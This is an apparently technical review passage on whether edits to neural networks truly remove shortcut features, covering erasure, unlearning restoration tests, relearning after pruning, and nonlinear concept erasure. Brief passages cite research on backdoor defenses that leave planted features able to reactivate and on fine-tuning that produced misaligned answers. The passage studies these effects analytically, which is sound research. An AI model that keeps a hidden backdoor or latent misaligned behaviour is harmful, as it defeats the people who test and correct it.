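Evidence Reset needs a mask of the cue for every test image, and its training directly rewards matching the cue-free prediction, which is almost the same as lowering the NCR. Last-layer retraining has neither advantage, so the comparison between the two methods should not be taken at face value.

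The reference image is also a problem. To make a background "cue-free", the researchers swapped land for water or water for land, so the new image has the opposite cue instead of none. Suppose a corrected classifier gives the bird in the example a probability of 75% on both backgrounds. It does not rely on the background, yet its NCR is 0.20 because 75% still differs from the original network's 60%. A new last layer can also change the NCR by making a classifier more or less confident for reasons unrelated to the background.

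Some of the NCR values are hard to reconcile with the definition. An unmodified network should have an NCR of exactly 1, but the table gives 0.89 and 0.92. Replacing the cue in the input should give 0, unless the replacement differed from the one in the reference image. The supplement also reports a Waterbirds test in which Evidence Reset, with accurate masks, reached a worst-group accuracy of 85.4% instead of 93.8%.

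Comparing the corrected model's own predictions on the two images would measure reliance more directly, and it would work equally well for edited and retrained models.

Removing one shortcut may also leave others. When Wang and Lu reset only the background in UrbanCars, its NCR fell from 1.00 to 0.16, but the accompanying object's NCR rose slightly to 1.05. Worst-group accuracy was 68.1%, compared with 80.1% when they reset the background and then the object.

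### Erasure compared with changes in the output

A comparison in the supplement bears more closely on projection. Wang and Lu applied several edits to the same frozen classifiers and trained a new linear probe for each edit on the last activation before the class scores. They fitted the erasure methods on data balanced by class and cue, so that these methods could not remove the cue merely by removing the class. They averaged the results over both datasets and both networks.

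| Edit | Accuracy of the cue probe | Worst-group accuracy | NCR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.4% | 61.8% | 1.00 |
| Setting the cue's positions to zero | 75.8% | 78.8% | 0.47 |
| INLP at the cue's positions | 51.8% | 81.8% | 0.31 |
| LEACE at the cue's positions | 50.9% | 82.6% | 0.28 |
| LEACE at every position | 50.4% | 82.1% | 0.27 |
| Evidence Reset | 53.7% | 85.6% | 0.16 |

LEACE brought probe accuracy closest to the 50% expected from guessing, but Evidence Reset had the lower residual. Ranking the edits by how well they erased the cue would therefore order them differently than ranking them by their effect on the output. Applying LEACE everywhere instead of only at the cue's positions made the probe slightly worse, but lowered accuracy on images where the cue matched the class from 96.2% to 95.4%.

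Wang and Lu conclude that making a cue undetectable to linear probes does not fully remove its effect on the decision. This is possible even at the last layer, as the two-unit code showed. But the residuals for LEACE are weaker evidence than they seem. Even an ideal eraser, which would make the prediction independent of the background, can produce an NCR of about 0.2, as in the example above, because the prediction might fall between those for land and water. LEACE may also change predictions by damaging other features. The NCR cannot distinguish either effect from remaining reliance.

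### A feature hidden behind a bias

*Hidden not Deleted* studies an autoencoder small enough to trace by hand, which makes it easier to see what an edit has left behind. An autoencoder is trained to compress its input and then reconstruct it. Here the input has 16 features, each present 10% of the time with a strength between 0.2 and 1. The encoder compresses them into four hidden units, and a linear layer followed by ReLU reconstructs all 16.

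Two of the features, A and B, point in opposite directions along one axis of the hidden layer, so no projection can remove B's contribution without also removing A's. When the researchers applied LEACE to B, a detector based on B's output fell to chance (AUROC 0.502), but the average squared error in reconstructing A rose from 0.020 to 0.044.

They instead suppressed B by adding a training penalty on its output while keeping the encoder fixed. This did not change A's reconstruction. Across 100 trained networks, the AUROC of B's output as a detector of B fell to 0.505, so B seemed to be gone.

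The researchers then restored a single number, the bias added to B's output before ReLU, to its value before suppression. This raised the average AUROC to 0.815. With a threshold that allowed about 1% false alarms, the output detected 35.5% of the inputs containing B. The recovery was incomplete, and the reconstructed strengths remained inaccurate.

Suppose B's output is ReLU(0.5*b* − 0.5*a* − 0.6), where *a* and *b* are the strengths of the two features. With *b* = 1 and *a* = 0, the sum before ReLU is −0.1, so the output is 0. It is also 0 for every other input. But the sum still rises with *b*, so changing the bias from −0.6 to −0.1 raises the output to 0.4 for that input and leaves it at 0 when only A is present. In all 100 networks, the sum still increased with B after suppression.

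The encoder was fixed, so B was expected to remain in the hidden layer. The result shows that an output can stop responding to B while the sum it is computed from still distinguishes B, and that changing one parameter can be enough to expose this. A and B did not need to share an axis. Restoring the bias gave almost the same AUROC at 14 other angles between them, down to a right angle.

#### Why recovery needs negative controls

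A larger output on inputs that contain B does not prove that the network can detect B again. The researchers tested another patch, which replaced ReLU with the absolute value. On inputs containing B, it reduced the average squared error from 0.397 to 0.229, almost as much as restoring the bias did (0.223). The patch would seem to have recovered B if judged on those inputs alone.

In the invented example, though, the absolute value gives an output of 0.1 when only B is present, 0.6 for an empty input and 1.1 when only A is present. In every trained network, the patch also responded more strongly to A alone than to B alone. Its average AUROC was 0.159, far worse than guessing, and its output averaged 0.77 when no features were present.

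The inputs without B are the negative control. A test of whether a watermark shortcut has returned also needs photographs without watermarks, because a patch that raises the "carton" score for every image would raise it for watermarked ones too.

#### When the encoder can change

The bias patch stopped working when the researchers let the encoder train during suppression. In a separate set of 30 networks, restoring the bias gave an AUROC of 0.820 with a fixed encoder and 0.501 with an encoder that trained at the same rate as the output layer. The trained encoder's weights for B had shrunk to about 1% of their original size, and the score of a linear probe on the hidden layer fell from 0.867 to 0.511.

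B's encoder weights shrank mainly because of training on the other 15 outputs, not the penalty on B's output. When the researchers started from networks with B already suppressed and trained only those 15 outputs, the weights shrank just as much. The same training with B always absent from the input did not change the weights. Training only B's output shrank them by about 12% on average.

B was independent of the other features, so it could not help predict them, and its contribution to the shared hidden units acted as noise. If B adds a direction *v* to the hidden layer, and the rest of the network responds to it in a fixed way, the average error over the *n* outputs rises by

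(σ²/n) vᵀHv

where σ² is B's variance and H measures how strongly the other outputs respond to each direction. Training can reduce this error by shrinking *v*, except in directions the other outputs ignore.

A watermark that correlates with the class differs because it helps predict the label, so keeping it can lower the training loss. The pressure that weakened B might also weaken an artifact if the images are balanced, but probably not if they contain the original correlation.

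Even in these networks, some information about B survived. The decision-tree probe described earlier had an AUROC of 0.931 before suppression and 0.72 after it. Adding noise to the hidden units, at 10% of their typical size before suppression, reduced the AUROC further to 0.502, which is close to chance. Suppression had left B's signal so faint that modest noise hid it.

Restoring a bias is also less reliable in other networks. With an extra trainable layer before the output, it raised the AUROC only to 0.538, compared with 0.787 before suppression. With GELU in place of ReLU, there was no loss to recover. B's AUROC stayed at 0.851 after suppression because GELU shrinks negative values without setting them all to zero. B's output did become about twenty times smaller, so a researcher who looked only at its size would miss that the AUROC hadn't changed.

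### Restoration tests on image classifiers

Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Suppression or Deletion*, applied a similar idea to full-size image classifiers. They took a ViT-B/16 transformer pretrained on a large image collection and fine-tuned it on ten classes. They then used 12 unlearning methods to make it forget one class (birds in CIFAR-10 or petrol pumps in ImageNette). Forgetting a class differs from ignoring an artifact, but both raise the question of whether the features are gone or merely disconnected.

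The test uses two networks, the original and the unlearned one:

1. A sparse autoencoder splits the activations at one layer into features, and the researchers select those most specific to the forgotten class. Ablating these features in the original network lowered accuracy on that class by more than 80 percentage points and changed accuracy on the other classes by less than one point.
2. They run the same image through both networks and change each selected feature in the unlearned network to h_unlearned + α(h_original − h_unlearned).
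3. They convert the result back into an activation and run the unlearned network's remaining layers on it.

If the network recognises the class again, they conclude that unlearning only suppressed the features. The table shows accuracy on the forgotten class for some of the methods.

| Method | Birds, no restoration | Birds, layer 8 | Birds, layer 10 | Petrol pumps, layer 8 | Petrol pumps, layer 10 |
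|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on random labels for the class | 0% | 100% | 100% | 4.3% | 99.8% |
| SalUn, which targets selected weights | 0% | 63.3% | 96.3% | 33.2% | 100% |
| Fine-tuning the pretrained model without the class | 0% | 95.7% | 99.4% | 43.4% | 99.0% |
| EU-K, which resets layers | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

At layer 10, restoration brought accuracy above 80% for eight of the 12 methods on both datasets. Jang and colleagues conclude that most methods suppress class features without deleting them. They attribute the recovery after fine-tuning without the class to features already learned in pretraining.

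The test does not establish this, because the restored values come from the original network. Suppose unlearning had destroyed every bird feature up to layer 9, so that each one was always 0 in the unlearned network. The researchers would still insert the original network's values, and if the later layers still responded to them, the network would output "bird". The test would then indicate suppression even though the unlearned network could no longer detect birds by itself.

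The strength of the intervention adds to the doubt. Setting α = 1 would return a feature to its original value, but Jang and colleagues used α = 10, so a feature whose value is 2 in the original network and 0 in the unlearned one becomes 20. Later layers would rarely, if ever, have received such values in training, so their response is weak evidence of how they process ordinary ones.

Restoration made the model fine-tuned without birds name them correctly almost every time, even though its "bird" output had never been trained on any. Features from pretraining may explain this, or the extreme values may have lowered the scores of the other nine classes, leaving "bird" as the highest. Testing a network with the same design but no pretraining on birds could help separate these explanations, and so could inserting random features at the same strength.

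A failed restoration is just as ambiguous. If EU-K resets layers after the one under test, those layers may no longer be able to use the inserted features. The network would then score 0%, and the test would count the features as deleted even though the earlier layers still compute them.

Restoration can show that the unlearned network's later layers still turn certain features into the forgotten answer. This matters for suppressed reliance because it means part of the old route is intact. Restoration doesn't show whether the earlier layers still supply those features, but a new probe trained on the unlearned network's own activations can test this.

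*Hidden not Deleted* patches the suppressed network with a bias, which has the same value for every input and so carries no information about which inputs contain B. Any ability to detect B afterwards must come from the suppressed network's own activations. Restoring values from the original network image by image would not show this, because those values supply the information whose survival is being tested.

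## Return of the shortcut under further training

A corrected classifier often goes through more training. For example, a hospital might fine-tune a downloaded classifier on its own X-rays, continuing training from the existing weights. If chest tubes and collapsed lungs also tend to appear together in those X-rays, fine-tuning may restore the shortcut that the correction removed.

### The pull on a zeroed weight

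Suppose the last layer of a classifier is logistic. It adds up weighted features to get a score and converts the score into a probability *p* that the label *y* is 1 rather than 0. One feature, *s*, is 1 if the artifact is present and −1 if it is absent, and a researcher has set its weight to zero. For a single image, the slope of the cross-entropy loss with respect to that weight is

(p − y)s

Training moves the weight opposite to the average slope. Suppose the artifact agrees with the label in 95% of the new images, and the classifier starts by giving every image a probability of 0.5. The slope is −0.5 for each image where they agree and 0.5 for the rest, so the average is 0.95 × (−0.5) + 0.05 × 0.5 = −0.45. The weight therefore starts growing at the first step.

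If no other feature helps and each step is 0.1 times the slope, the weight reaches 0.40 after ten steps. Adding the artifact to an image then raises the predicted probability from 40% to 60%. The weight eventually settles at 2.94, where the prediction matches the 95% agreement in the data.

The pull can be much weaker under other conditions:

| Change to the example | Average slope for the zeroed weight |
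|---|---|
| None | −0.45 |
| The classifier already gives every correct label a probability of 99% | −0.009 |
| The artifact agrees with the label in only half of the images | 0 |
| The artifact feature has a value of 0 in every new image | 0 |
| A fixed projection sets the feature to 0 before the last layer | 0 |

A classifier that already predicts the labels well has little error left for the artifact to reduce, so the shortcut returns slowly. A few difficult images can still drive its return. If the classifier is certain and correct on 90% of the images but gives the correct label a probability of 0.5 on the rest, the slope is −0.045, all of it from the difficult images. An edit that damages the intended features leaves more difficult images, so the shortcut returns more easily.

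Balanced data and data without the artifact both leave a zeroed weight at zero, but only balanced data weaken a shortcut that is still active. If the weight is 2.94, balanced data give a slope of 0.45, which pushes the weight down. In data without the artifact, the feature is always 0 and the slope is zero, so fine-tuning leaves the shortcut unchanged.

### Training behind a fixed projection

If a projection stays in front of the last layer, the gradient for that layer's weights has no component along the erased direction. If the earlier layers are also frozen, the last layer can regain the shortcut only by using information that the projection did not remove.

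In an example from *LEACE*, a logistic classifier predicted people's professions from frozen BERT embeddings of their short biographies. For each profession, the team measured the gender gap in the true positive rate, which is the difference between the share of women and the share of men in that profession whom the classifier labeled correctly. They then took the root mean square of the gaps over all professions.

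| Classifier | Embeddings | Accuracy | Gender gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 79.3% | 0.198 |
| Original | After LEACE | 77.3% | 0.084 |
| Refitted | After LEACE | 78.1% | 0.158 |

Refitting raised accuracy by 0.8 percentage points but undid about 65% of the reduction in the gap. The gap could widen again because LEACE can leave gender linearly readable within a profession, as it did in Pont and Garth's tests on surgeons and nurses.

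However, the new gap may not be the old bias. Because a larger share of the men than of the women are surgeons, equalising the average "surgeon" scores of women and men may require scoring female surgeons higher than male ones, just as LEACE made treated collapsed lungs harder to detect. Squaring the gaps hides their direction, so the increase from 0.084 to 0.158 doesn't show which gender the refitted classifier favours.

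#### When the earlier layers can change

If further training also updates the layers before the projection, it can move the artifact into a direction that the projection doesn't remove. Suppose a layer has a cardboard unit and a watermark unit, and the projection deletes the watermark unit. The last layer gives the cardboard unit a weight of 2. In an earlier layer, the weight from the watermark signal to the cardboard unit is zero.

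By the chain rule, the slope for this earlier weight is the slope from the logistic example multiplied by 2, or −0.90 while the predictions are still near 0.5. The watermark therefore starts entering the cardboard unit immediately, and the projection does not prevent this.

Fel and colleagues proved a general version of this result for a two-layer linear network. The old encoding along the erased direction stays frozen, while a new one grows along the direction the last layer already uses, in proportion to the correlation between the artifact and the model's errors. In their simulation, the correlation between the unwanted feature and the last layer's main input coordinate rose from 0.02 to 0.61. In a residual network, every block before the projection receives the same kind of training signal, so any of them can help rebuild the feature.

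The rebuilt feature initially shares its direction with the intended features, which makes it hard to remove again. In a toy residual network, a model that ignored the unwanted feature could reach an accuracy of 0.652. When the projection was refitted at intervals of 20 steps or more, each new projection also deleted intended features, and accuracy fell to about 0.50. Keeping the first projection throughout training and applying a new one only at the end left accuracy only slightly below 0.652. By then, the unwanted feature's direction had moved away from those of the intended features. The comparison used only one run per setting.

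#### The moving background direction in Waterbirds

Fel and colleagues saw the same kind of movement in an image classifier. They trained all of DINOv2 on their version of Waterbirds, this time replacing the projection with a penalty on changes in the class score along the background direction.

Without a penalty, the background direction barely moved. Penalizing the original direction raised worst-group accuracy, but the background moved to a new direction that the penalty did not cover. Recomputing the direction every 50 steps tracked this change and raised worst-group accuracy from about 85% to 95%. With longer intervals, the background's effect on the score fell sharply after each update but could then grow back.

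How often the direction needs updating depends on the learning rate and the remaining error. Each update blocks the route the model had started to use, which increases the error and strengthens the training pressure toward another route. This pressure weakens as the model learns to recognise the birds themselves.

A change in direction does not by itself show that a model relies on the feature again. In one of the team's language-model experiments, the direction for harmfulness turned by about 50 degrees during training, but the original probe's AUROC fell only from 0.87 to 0.84. In Waterbirds, the gain in worst-group accuracy is better evidence that the moving background direction mattered.

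#### Projecting the weight updates

Another approach is to restrict the weight updates and leave the activations alone. Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, did this with language models:

1. They fine-tune the model normally and, for each weight matrix they adapt, find the pattern that accounts for the largest part of the change. The pattern pairs one input direction with one output direction.
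2. They discard the fine-tuned model and start again from the pretrained one.
3. They fine-tune it on the same data, but delete that pattern from every gradient.

In the logistic example, this would mean holding the artifact's weight at its current value. The model could keep using the feature as before but couldn't rely on it more through that weight.

Ordinary fine-tuning on insecure code made a 32-billion-parameter coding model give harmful or otherwise misaligned answers to unrelated questions. The method eliminated these answers while keeping 98% of the fine-tuned model's performance on the coding task.

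The method might not always prevent a shortcut, because it finds the pattern in an unrestricted training run, and a restricted run could learn the same shortcut through a different pattern. Something similar happened with Waterbirds, where the model's encoding of the background moved away from what a fixed penalty targeted.

### Relearning after pruning

Whether a pruned unit can recover depends on which of its weights the researcher set to zero. If only the outgoing weights are zero, further training can increase them, as in the logistic example.

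If the incoming weights and bias are also zero, a ReLU or GELU unit always outputs zero. The outgoing weights then get zero gradient because the unit's output is zero, and the incoming weights get zero gradient because the outgoing weights are zero. The unit cannot recover, so the network can only rebuild the feature in other units.

Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, studied relearning in three early language models, DistilBERT, DistilGPT2 and GPT-2. They fine-tuned each model for three passes through the data to find names of people, places and organisations in text. They then ranked the model's neurons by how differently each neuron responded to place names and to other words, pruned the top half, and retrained the model on the same task.

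The table shows F1 scores for finding all types of names. F1 combines the share of reported names that are correct with the share of real names that the model finds. A perfect score is 1.

| Stage | DistilBERT, place-name neurons pruned | DistilGPT2, place-name neurons pruned | DistilGPT2, random neurons pruned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before pruning | 0.937 | 0.434 | 0.443 |
| After pruning | 0.034 | 0.385 | 0.219 |
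| After 2 epochs of retraining | 0.915 | 0.454 | 0.330 |
| After 8 epochs of retraining | 0.928 | 0.507 | 0.453 |

DistilBERT lost almost all of its ability to find names after pruning, but regained most of it within two epochs of retraining. The neurons most responsive to place names also shifted to earlier layers. Before pruning, they made up 22% of the neurons in the last layer and 14% in layer 4. After retraining, they made up 9% and 20% of the remaining neurons in those layers. In GPT-2, they were spread more evenly across the layers after retraining.

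Lo and colleagues suggest that some neurons were "primed" to take over because they already responded to related words. One DistilBERT neuron originally responded most to words such as "1970", "Bronze" and "Egyptian". After two epochs, its top words included "Palestinian", "Maltese" and "Damascus". After eight, they included "Maltese" and "Malaysian" as well as "Bronze" and "Egyptian", so the neuron had combined its old and new roles. Lo and colleagues caution that the link between a neuron's old and new concepts is not clear-cut.

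The study is good evidence that a network can recover a skill after losing half its neurons, but weaker evidence about shortcuts. The ranking compares neurons with each other, so some will always rank highest for place names, even in a model that barely represents them. In DistilGPT2, pruning random neurons did more damage than pruning the place-name neurons, which casts doubt on whether the ranking found the neurons that mattered most. Place names were also part of the task, so retraining directly rewarded the models for relearning them.

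The fast recovery does not show that traces of the old concept survived. The original fine-tuning took only three epochs, so two may have been enough to relearn the task from general language features.

### Shortcuts that survive fine-tuning

There is little direct evidence on whether shortcuts return when pruned or projected image classifiers are trained further. No published study seems to have removed an artifact's influence from a trained classifier, fine-tuned the classifier on images in which the artifact predicts the label, and measured how much its reliance on the artifact returns.

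The closest work on repaired classifiers concerns backdoors, which are shortcuts that an attacker plants. *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* (2024) warns that a repaired model may still contain the planted features even if it seldom responds to the trigger, and that these features can become active again.

Most other studies test whether the bias of an uncorrected classifier survives fine-tuning. *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?* (Salman, Jain and colleagues, 2022) begins with the same formula as the logistic example. Each update is a multiple of a training image's features, so fine-tuning can't change the classifier along directions that never occur in the new images.

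Researchers added a yellow square to some of the dog photographs in ImageNet and trained ResNet-18 networks on the modified dataset. They then adapted the networks to other datasets and counted how often adding a square to a correctly classified image made the prediction wrong.

| New data | Only the last layer trained | All layers trained |
|---|---|---|
| No squares | The networks remained sensitive to the square | They remained sensitive, but less so |
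| Squares spread evenly over the classes | Some sensitivity remained | The sensitivity disappeared |

When all layers were trained, the results mostly matched the logistic example, in which training on data without the artifact preserves a shortcut and training on balanced data removes it. When only the last layer was trained, balanced data were not enough to remove the shortcut, probably because the square changed the frozen features in ways that one linear layer could not fully cancel.

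Naturally occurring shortcuts also survived. ImageNet classifiers associate yellow circles with tennis balls, and this association still affected their predictions after fine-tuning on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs with no tennis-ball class. Networks trained only on CIFAR-10 were not sensitive to the circles.

#### How much new data it takes

In *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, Wang and Russakovsky (2023) measured how quickly new data override an old bias. They trained a ResNet-50 to recognise gender in photographs of celebrities, and three control networks to recognise hats, fringes or chubby faces. They then fine-tuned every layer of these networks to detect other attributes and compared the false positive rates for women and men.

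With 1,024 images, the network trained on gender was more biased than the controls for four of the 11 attributes: earrings, brown hair, blond hair and bags under the eyes. The old bias had more influence when an attribute was harder to learn than gender and when it was more strongly correlated with gender in the new data.

The difference between the gender network and a control network disappeared with about 512 images for earrings and about 4,096 for bags under the eyes. Wang and Russakovsky think Salman and colleagues found more persistent bias because they froze some layers.

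Making the new data more balanced also helped. In one test, women made up 20% of the people with bags under their eyes. Raising this share to 30% in the fine-tuning data reduced the gap in false positive rates from 0.46 to 0.27, with the AUROC unchanged at 0.88. At 40%, the gap was 0.05 and the AUROC was 0.85. A modest correction to the data can prevent much of the bias, even if the artifact is still correlated with the label.

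#### Bias from a later task

Later training can also make a classifier more biased on a task it has already learned. *Continual Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlation* (2023) trained image classifiers on successive tasks, with some images in colour and others in greyscale. Bias from the second task carried over to the first, especially with training methods that let the network change more. When the second task was unbiased, the classifiers consistently ended up less biased on the first.

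Freezing the parameters used for the first task prevented any such effect because the predictions for that task could no longer change. This suggests a trade-off for a corrected classifier between adapting fully to new data and preserving the correction.

### Old features or a newly learned shortcut

A classifier that relies on an artifact after fine-tuning may have reconnected its old features, or it may have learned the shortcut again from the new data. One way to find out is to take a control model that never had the shortcut and train it on the same new data. If the control does not learn the shortcut, the new data alone can't explain the shortcut's return.

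In *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) used such a control with RoBERTa, a pretrained language model. They projected a bias subspace out of its word embeddings and then fine-tuned the model to predict professions from more than 400,000 biographies. The projection reduced the measured bias of the pretrained model but had almost no effect on the bias of the fine-tuned one. Surgeons whose biographies used "he" were still 1.3 times as likely to be classified correctly as those whose biographies used "she".

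The control was a RoBERTa network with random initial weights. After the same fine-tuning on biographies, its gender gaps across professions correlated at 0.93 with those of the pretrained model. The biographies alone were therefore enough to produce the bias.

A second task gave the opposite result. Steed and colleagues trained models with and without pretraining to detect toxic comments, after deleting every comment that mentioned certain identity terms, such as "gay". The pretrained model's biases still had a correlation of 0.93 with its biases after training on the full data. For the model without pretraining, the correlation was only 0.09. Since the terms were missing from the new data, the pretrained model's bias must have come largely from pretraining.

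Balancing the number of women and men in each profession hardly changed the pretrained model's gaps. This seems to contradict the prediction that balanced data do not pull a model back toward the shortcut, but the wording can still differ by gender after the numbers are balanced. If biographies of female surgeons describe their work differently from those of male surgeons, a classifier can still recognise one group less accurately.

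A correction made before fine-tuning can also last. *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020) reduced a language model's bias through training instead of projection, then replaced its classification layer and fine-tuned it on a new task without further correction. The earlier training could still reduce bias on the new task. The method of correction may explain the difference from Steed and colleagues' result, since training can change every layer while their projection changed only the word embeddings.

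If the corrected model and the control both develop the shortcut, as with the biographies, the final result does not show whether old features helped. The speed of learning is more informative. If a corrected image classifier returns to a given level of reliance on the shortcut after 200 biased images, and a control needs 2,000 to reach that level, the corrected classifier probably still had useful remnants of the old shortcut. If both need 2,000, the corrected classifier probably learned the shortcut afresh.

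For a fair comparison, the control should have the same architecture and general pretraining as the corrected classifier but learn the original task from images without the artifact. It should also undergo the same pruning or projection, so that damage from the edit affects both networks. Even a control that never learned the shortcut may encode the artifact, so if both networks learned the shortcut equally fast under further training, that would not show that the corrected classifier had lost all information about the artifact.

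## Whether all artifact information can be erased

LEACE blocks linear probes. To block every possible probe, including nonlinear ones, an edit would have to make the activation statistically independent of the artifact, so that images with and without a watermark have the same distribution of activations, not just the same average. Recent methods come close to this on text, judging by the probes used to test them, but no one has shown that they can achieve full independence in general. When the artifact is correlated with the label, full independence also limits how well the activation can predict the label, whatever method is used.

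### Kernel methods

One way to extend linear erasure is to compute nonlinear features of the activation and erase the artifact linearly from those features. A kernel, which measures how similar two activations are, makes this possible without computing the features explicitly. Each kernel corresponds to a particular list of features, and the list for the popular Gaussian kernel, exp(−‖x − y‖²/2σ²), is infinitely long.

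Researchers built kernel versions of RLACE and SAL, but *LEACE* notes that edits fitted with one kernel did not work well against others. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) explains that such an edit protects only against linear readers of the feature space in which it was fitted. A reader that combines those features nonlinearly can still find the artifact.

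For example, suppose the kernel's features for the two-unit watermark code are *u*, *v* and their product *uv*, which is 1 with the watermark and −1 without it. Linear erasure makes the third feature constant and leaves the other two unchanged. No linear classifier on the three features can then detect the watermark, but multiplying the first two recovers it.

Later methods reverse the order. They edit the activation first, and then use a kernel to check whether the two groups still differ.

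### LEOPARD: matching distributions with a projection

Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, introduced LEOPARD, which looks for a projection that makes the two groups' distributions as similar as possible. It measures the difference between them by the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

MMD² = E[k(a, a′)] + E[k(b, b′)] − 2E[k(a, b)]

Here *k* is the kernel, *a* and *a′* are activations of two random watermarked images, and *b* and *b′* are activations of two random clean ones. The result is positive if images resemble others in their own group more than those in the other group. With a Gaussian kernel, it is zero only if the two distributions are identical.

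In the two-unit code, both groups have the same average, but with σ = 1 their MMD² is 0.75. Deleting unit *v* brings the MMD² to zero, because *u* is 1 or −1 equally often with and without the watermark. A projection can therefore erase even a purely nonlinear code if it deletes enough directions, but it also deletes any other information in those directions.

The researcher chooses how many directions to keep, and LEOPARD searches for the best projection of that size by gradient descent. It works better if LEACE removes the linear signal first. Saillenfest and Lemberger tested this combination on three text datasets, using small neural networks as probes and averaging over five runs:

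| Data | Concept removed | Directions kept | Probe accuracy before | Probe accuracy after | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe word vectors | Gender | 125 | 100% | 51.8% | 50% |
| Biographies (BERT) | Gender | 150 | 99.4% | 55.9% | 53.5% |
| Biographies (BERT) | Gender | 50 | 99.4% | 54.1% | 53.5% |
| Tweets (DeepMoji) | Race | 15 | 88.0% | 57.2% | 50% |

On the tweets, the probe stayed seven points above guessing even when only 15 directions were left. Saillenfest and Lemberger acknowledge that projections are poorly suited to concepts encoded nonlinearly, since strong erasure may require deleting a large subspace.

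### Obliviator: removing dependence gradually

Obliviator, the method of Akbari and colleagues, uses a neural network instead of a projection. It measures dependence with the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which adds up the squared covariances between the kernel features of the activation and those of the label. For a yes-or-no artifact, this is proportional to MMD². The method repeats two steps:

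1. Train a small network to rewrite the activation so that its HSIC with the artifact falls, while its HSIC with the original activation stays high. If task labels are available, the network also tries to keep its HSIC with them high.
2. Find functions of the rewritten activation that covary strongly with the information worth keeping but not with the artifact. Their values become the input to the next round.

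A single round did not fully erase the unwanted attribute, even with a larger network. Accuracy on that attribute fell at first, then levelled off and began to oscillate.

Akbari and colleagues used Obliviator to remove gender from representations of biographies and race from representations of tweets, taken from BERT and other language models. They tested each edit with ten probes (three neural networks with two hidden layers and seven support vector machines with Gaussian kernels) and reported the highest accuracy. After Obliviator, even the best probe's accuracy was close to chance. In the main BERT comparisons, the best probe was still 8 to 14 percentage points above chance after the best competing method.

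Their tests also show that relying on a single kind of probe can be misleading. After a one-round edit with a four-layer network, the neural-network probes were at chance, but a support vector machine still reached about 80%. When Akbari and colleagues used the second step to reduce the number of dimensions, the neural networks did about as well as the support vector machine. The edit had left the information in place, but the neural networks had at first failed to learn it. LEOPARD's results, which come from neural-network probes alone, might have the same weakness.

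Another check gives better evidence that Obliviator works. As erasure progressed, even the training accuracy of a five-layer network fell to near chance. A large network can usually memorise its training examples, so this suggests that the two groups now overlapped closely.

### An encoder and decoder

*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, October 2026) proposed a simpler method. An encoder turns the activation *x* into a code *z*, and a decoder reconstructs *x* from *z* and the artifact label *c*. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the HSIC between *z* and *c*. Because the decoder receives the label separately, *z* does not need to contain it.

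They call the result perfectly nonlinearly guarded if it meets two conditions:

- The code *z* has no mutual information with the artifact, so no reader can predict the artifact from *z* better than by guessing.
- No other code computed from *x* that meets the first condition contains more information about *x*.

The second condition rules out useless solutions, such as giving every image the same code. In the two-unit example, *z* = *u* meets both conditions, because *u* contains no information about the watermark, and a decoder can compute *v* if it is given *u* and whether there is a watermark.

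Simai and colleagues proved that exact reconstruction and exact independence are together enough for perfect nonlinear guardedness. If *z* is independent of *c*, then

I(x; z) = H(x | c) − H(x | z, c)

The left side is the information the code contains about the activation. On the right, H(x | c) is the uncertainty about the activation when only the label is known, and the encoder cannot change this uncertainty. H(x | z, c) is the uncertainty that remains when the code is also known. Exact reconstruction makes this term zero, so the code contains as much information about the activation as any independent code could.

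The theorem doesn't show that training will reach these conditions. It also assumes that the activation combines the artifact with other content independent of it. That assumption would be reasonable for a watermark stamped on random images, but not for chest tubes, which appear mostly in X-rays of collapsed lungs.

In a simulation, Simai and colleagues gradually broke this assumption by making a four-valued concept depend increasingly on one of three hidden numbers. The method still erased the concept, and nonlinear probes stayed near chance at predicting it from the code. But it did so only by discarding legitimate information tied to the concept, so that number became harder to recover as the dependence grew. The other two numbers remained almost perfectly recoverable.

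#### What the probes could still read

The table compares BERT results for gender in biographies. The last three rows are approximate and come from Simai and colleagues, who used probes with five hidden layers and reported the best of three attempts. The LEOPARD rows come from the LEOPARD paper, which probably used weaker probes.

| Method | Gender accuracy of nonlinear probe | Profession accuracy |
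|---|---|---|
| None | 99.4% | 80% |
| LEOPARD, 150 directions | 55.9% | 65.5% |
| LEOPARD, 50 directions | 54.1% | 54.1% |
| Obliviator, without profession labels | 56% | 56% |
| Obliviator, with profession labels | 56% | 61% |
| Encoder–decoder | 56% | 74% |

Always guessing "male" is right about 54% of the time. At the same gender accuracy, the encoder–decoder kept much more information about profession than Obliviator did, so erasing gender did not require most of Obliviator's loss.

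Simai and colleagues also tried a four-layer network, support vector machines and a nearest-neighbour classifier. On the biographies, these classifiers scored between 54.3% and 56.8%. When predicting race from tweets, they stayed within one percentage point of chance on the sentiment dataset, but reached up to 57.3% on a balanced dataset about whether tweets mention other users.

A more direct test showed that the codes still depended weakly on race. Simai and colleagues computed the HSIC between the codes and race on held-out tweets, and compared it with values computed after shuffling the race labels. They ran this test on 20 samples of 1,000 tweets and 20 samples of 5,000 from each dataset. If the codes were independent of race, about one sample in 20 would fail by chance. None of the samples of 1,000 failed. Of the samples of 5,000, 13 failed in the mentions dataset and 10 in the sentiment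 dataset, even though every additional probe had been within a point of guessing there.

These results are all for text, and the methods might perform differently on artifacts in image classifiers. Obliviator and the encoder also produce a new code, which a classifier's existing head cannot use. The researcher would have to train a new head, or use the decoder, with the artifact label always set to "absent", to turn each code back into an activation.

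### The cryptographic worst case

Better methods may get closer to independence, but possibly none will ever work for every activation. *LEACE* conjectures that protecting against every nonlinear reader without destroying other information is computationally intractable, unless the process that generated the data is known in detail. The reasoning is that erasing a concept is probably at least as hard as finding it, and finding it can be made practically impossible.

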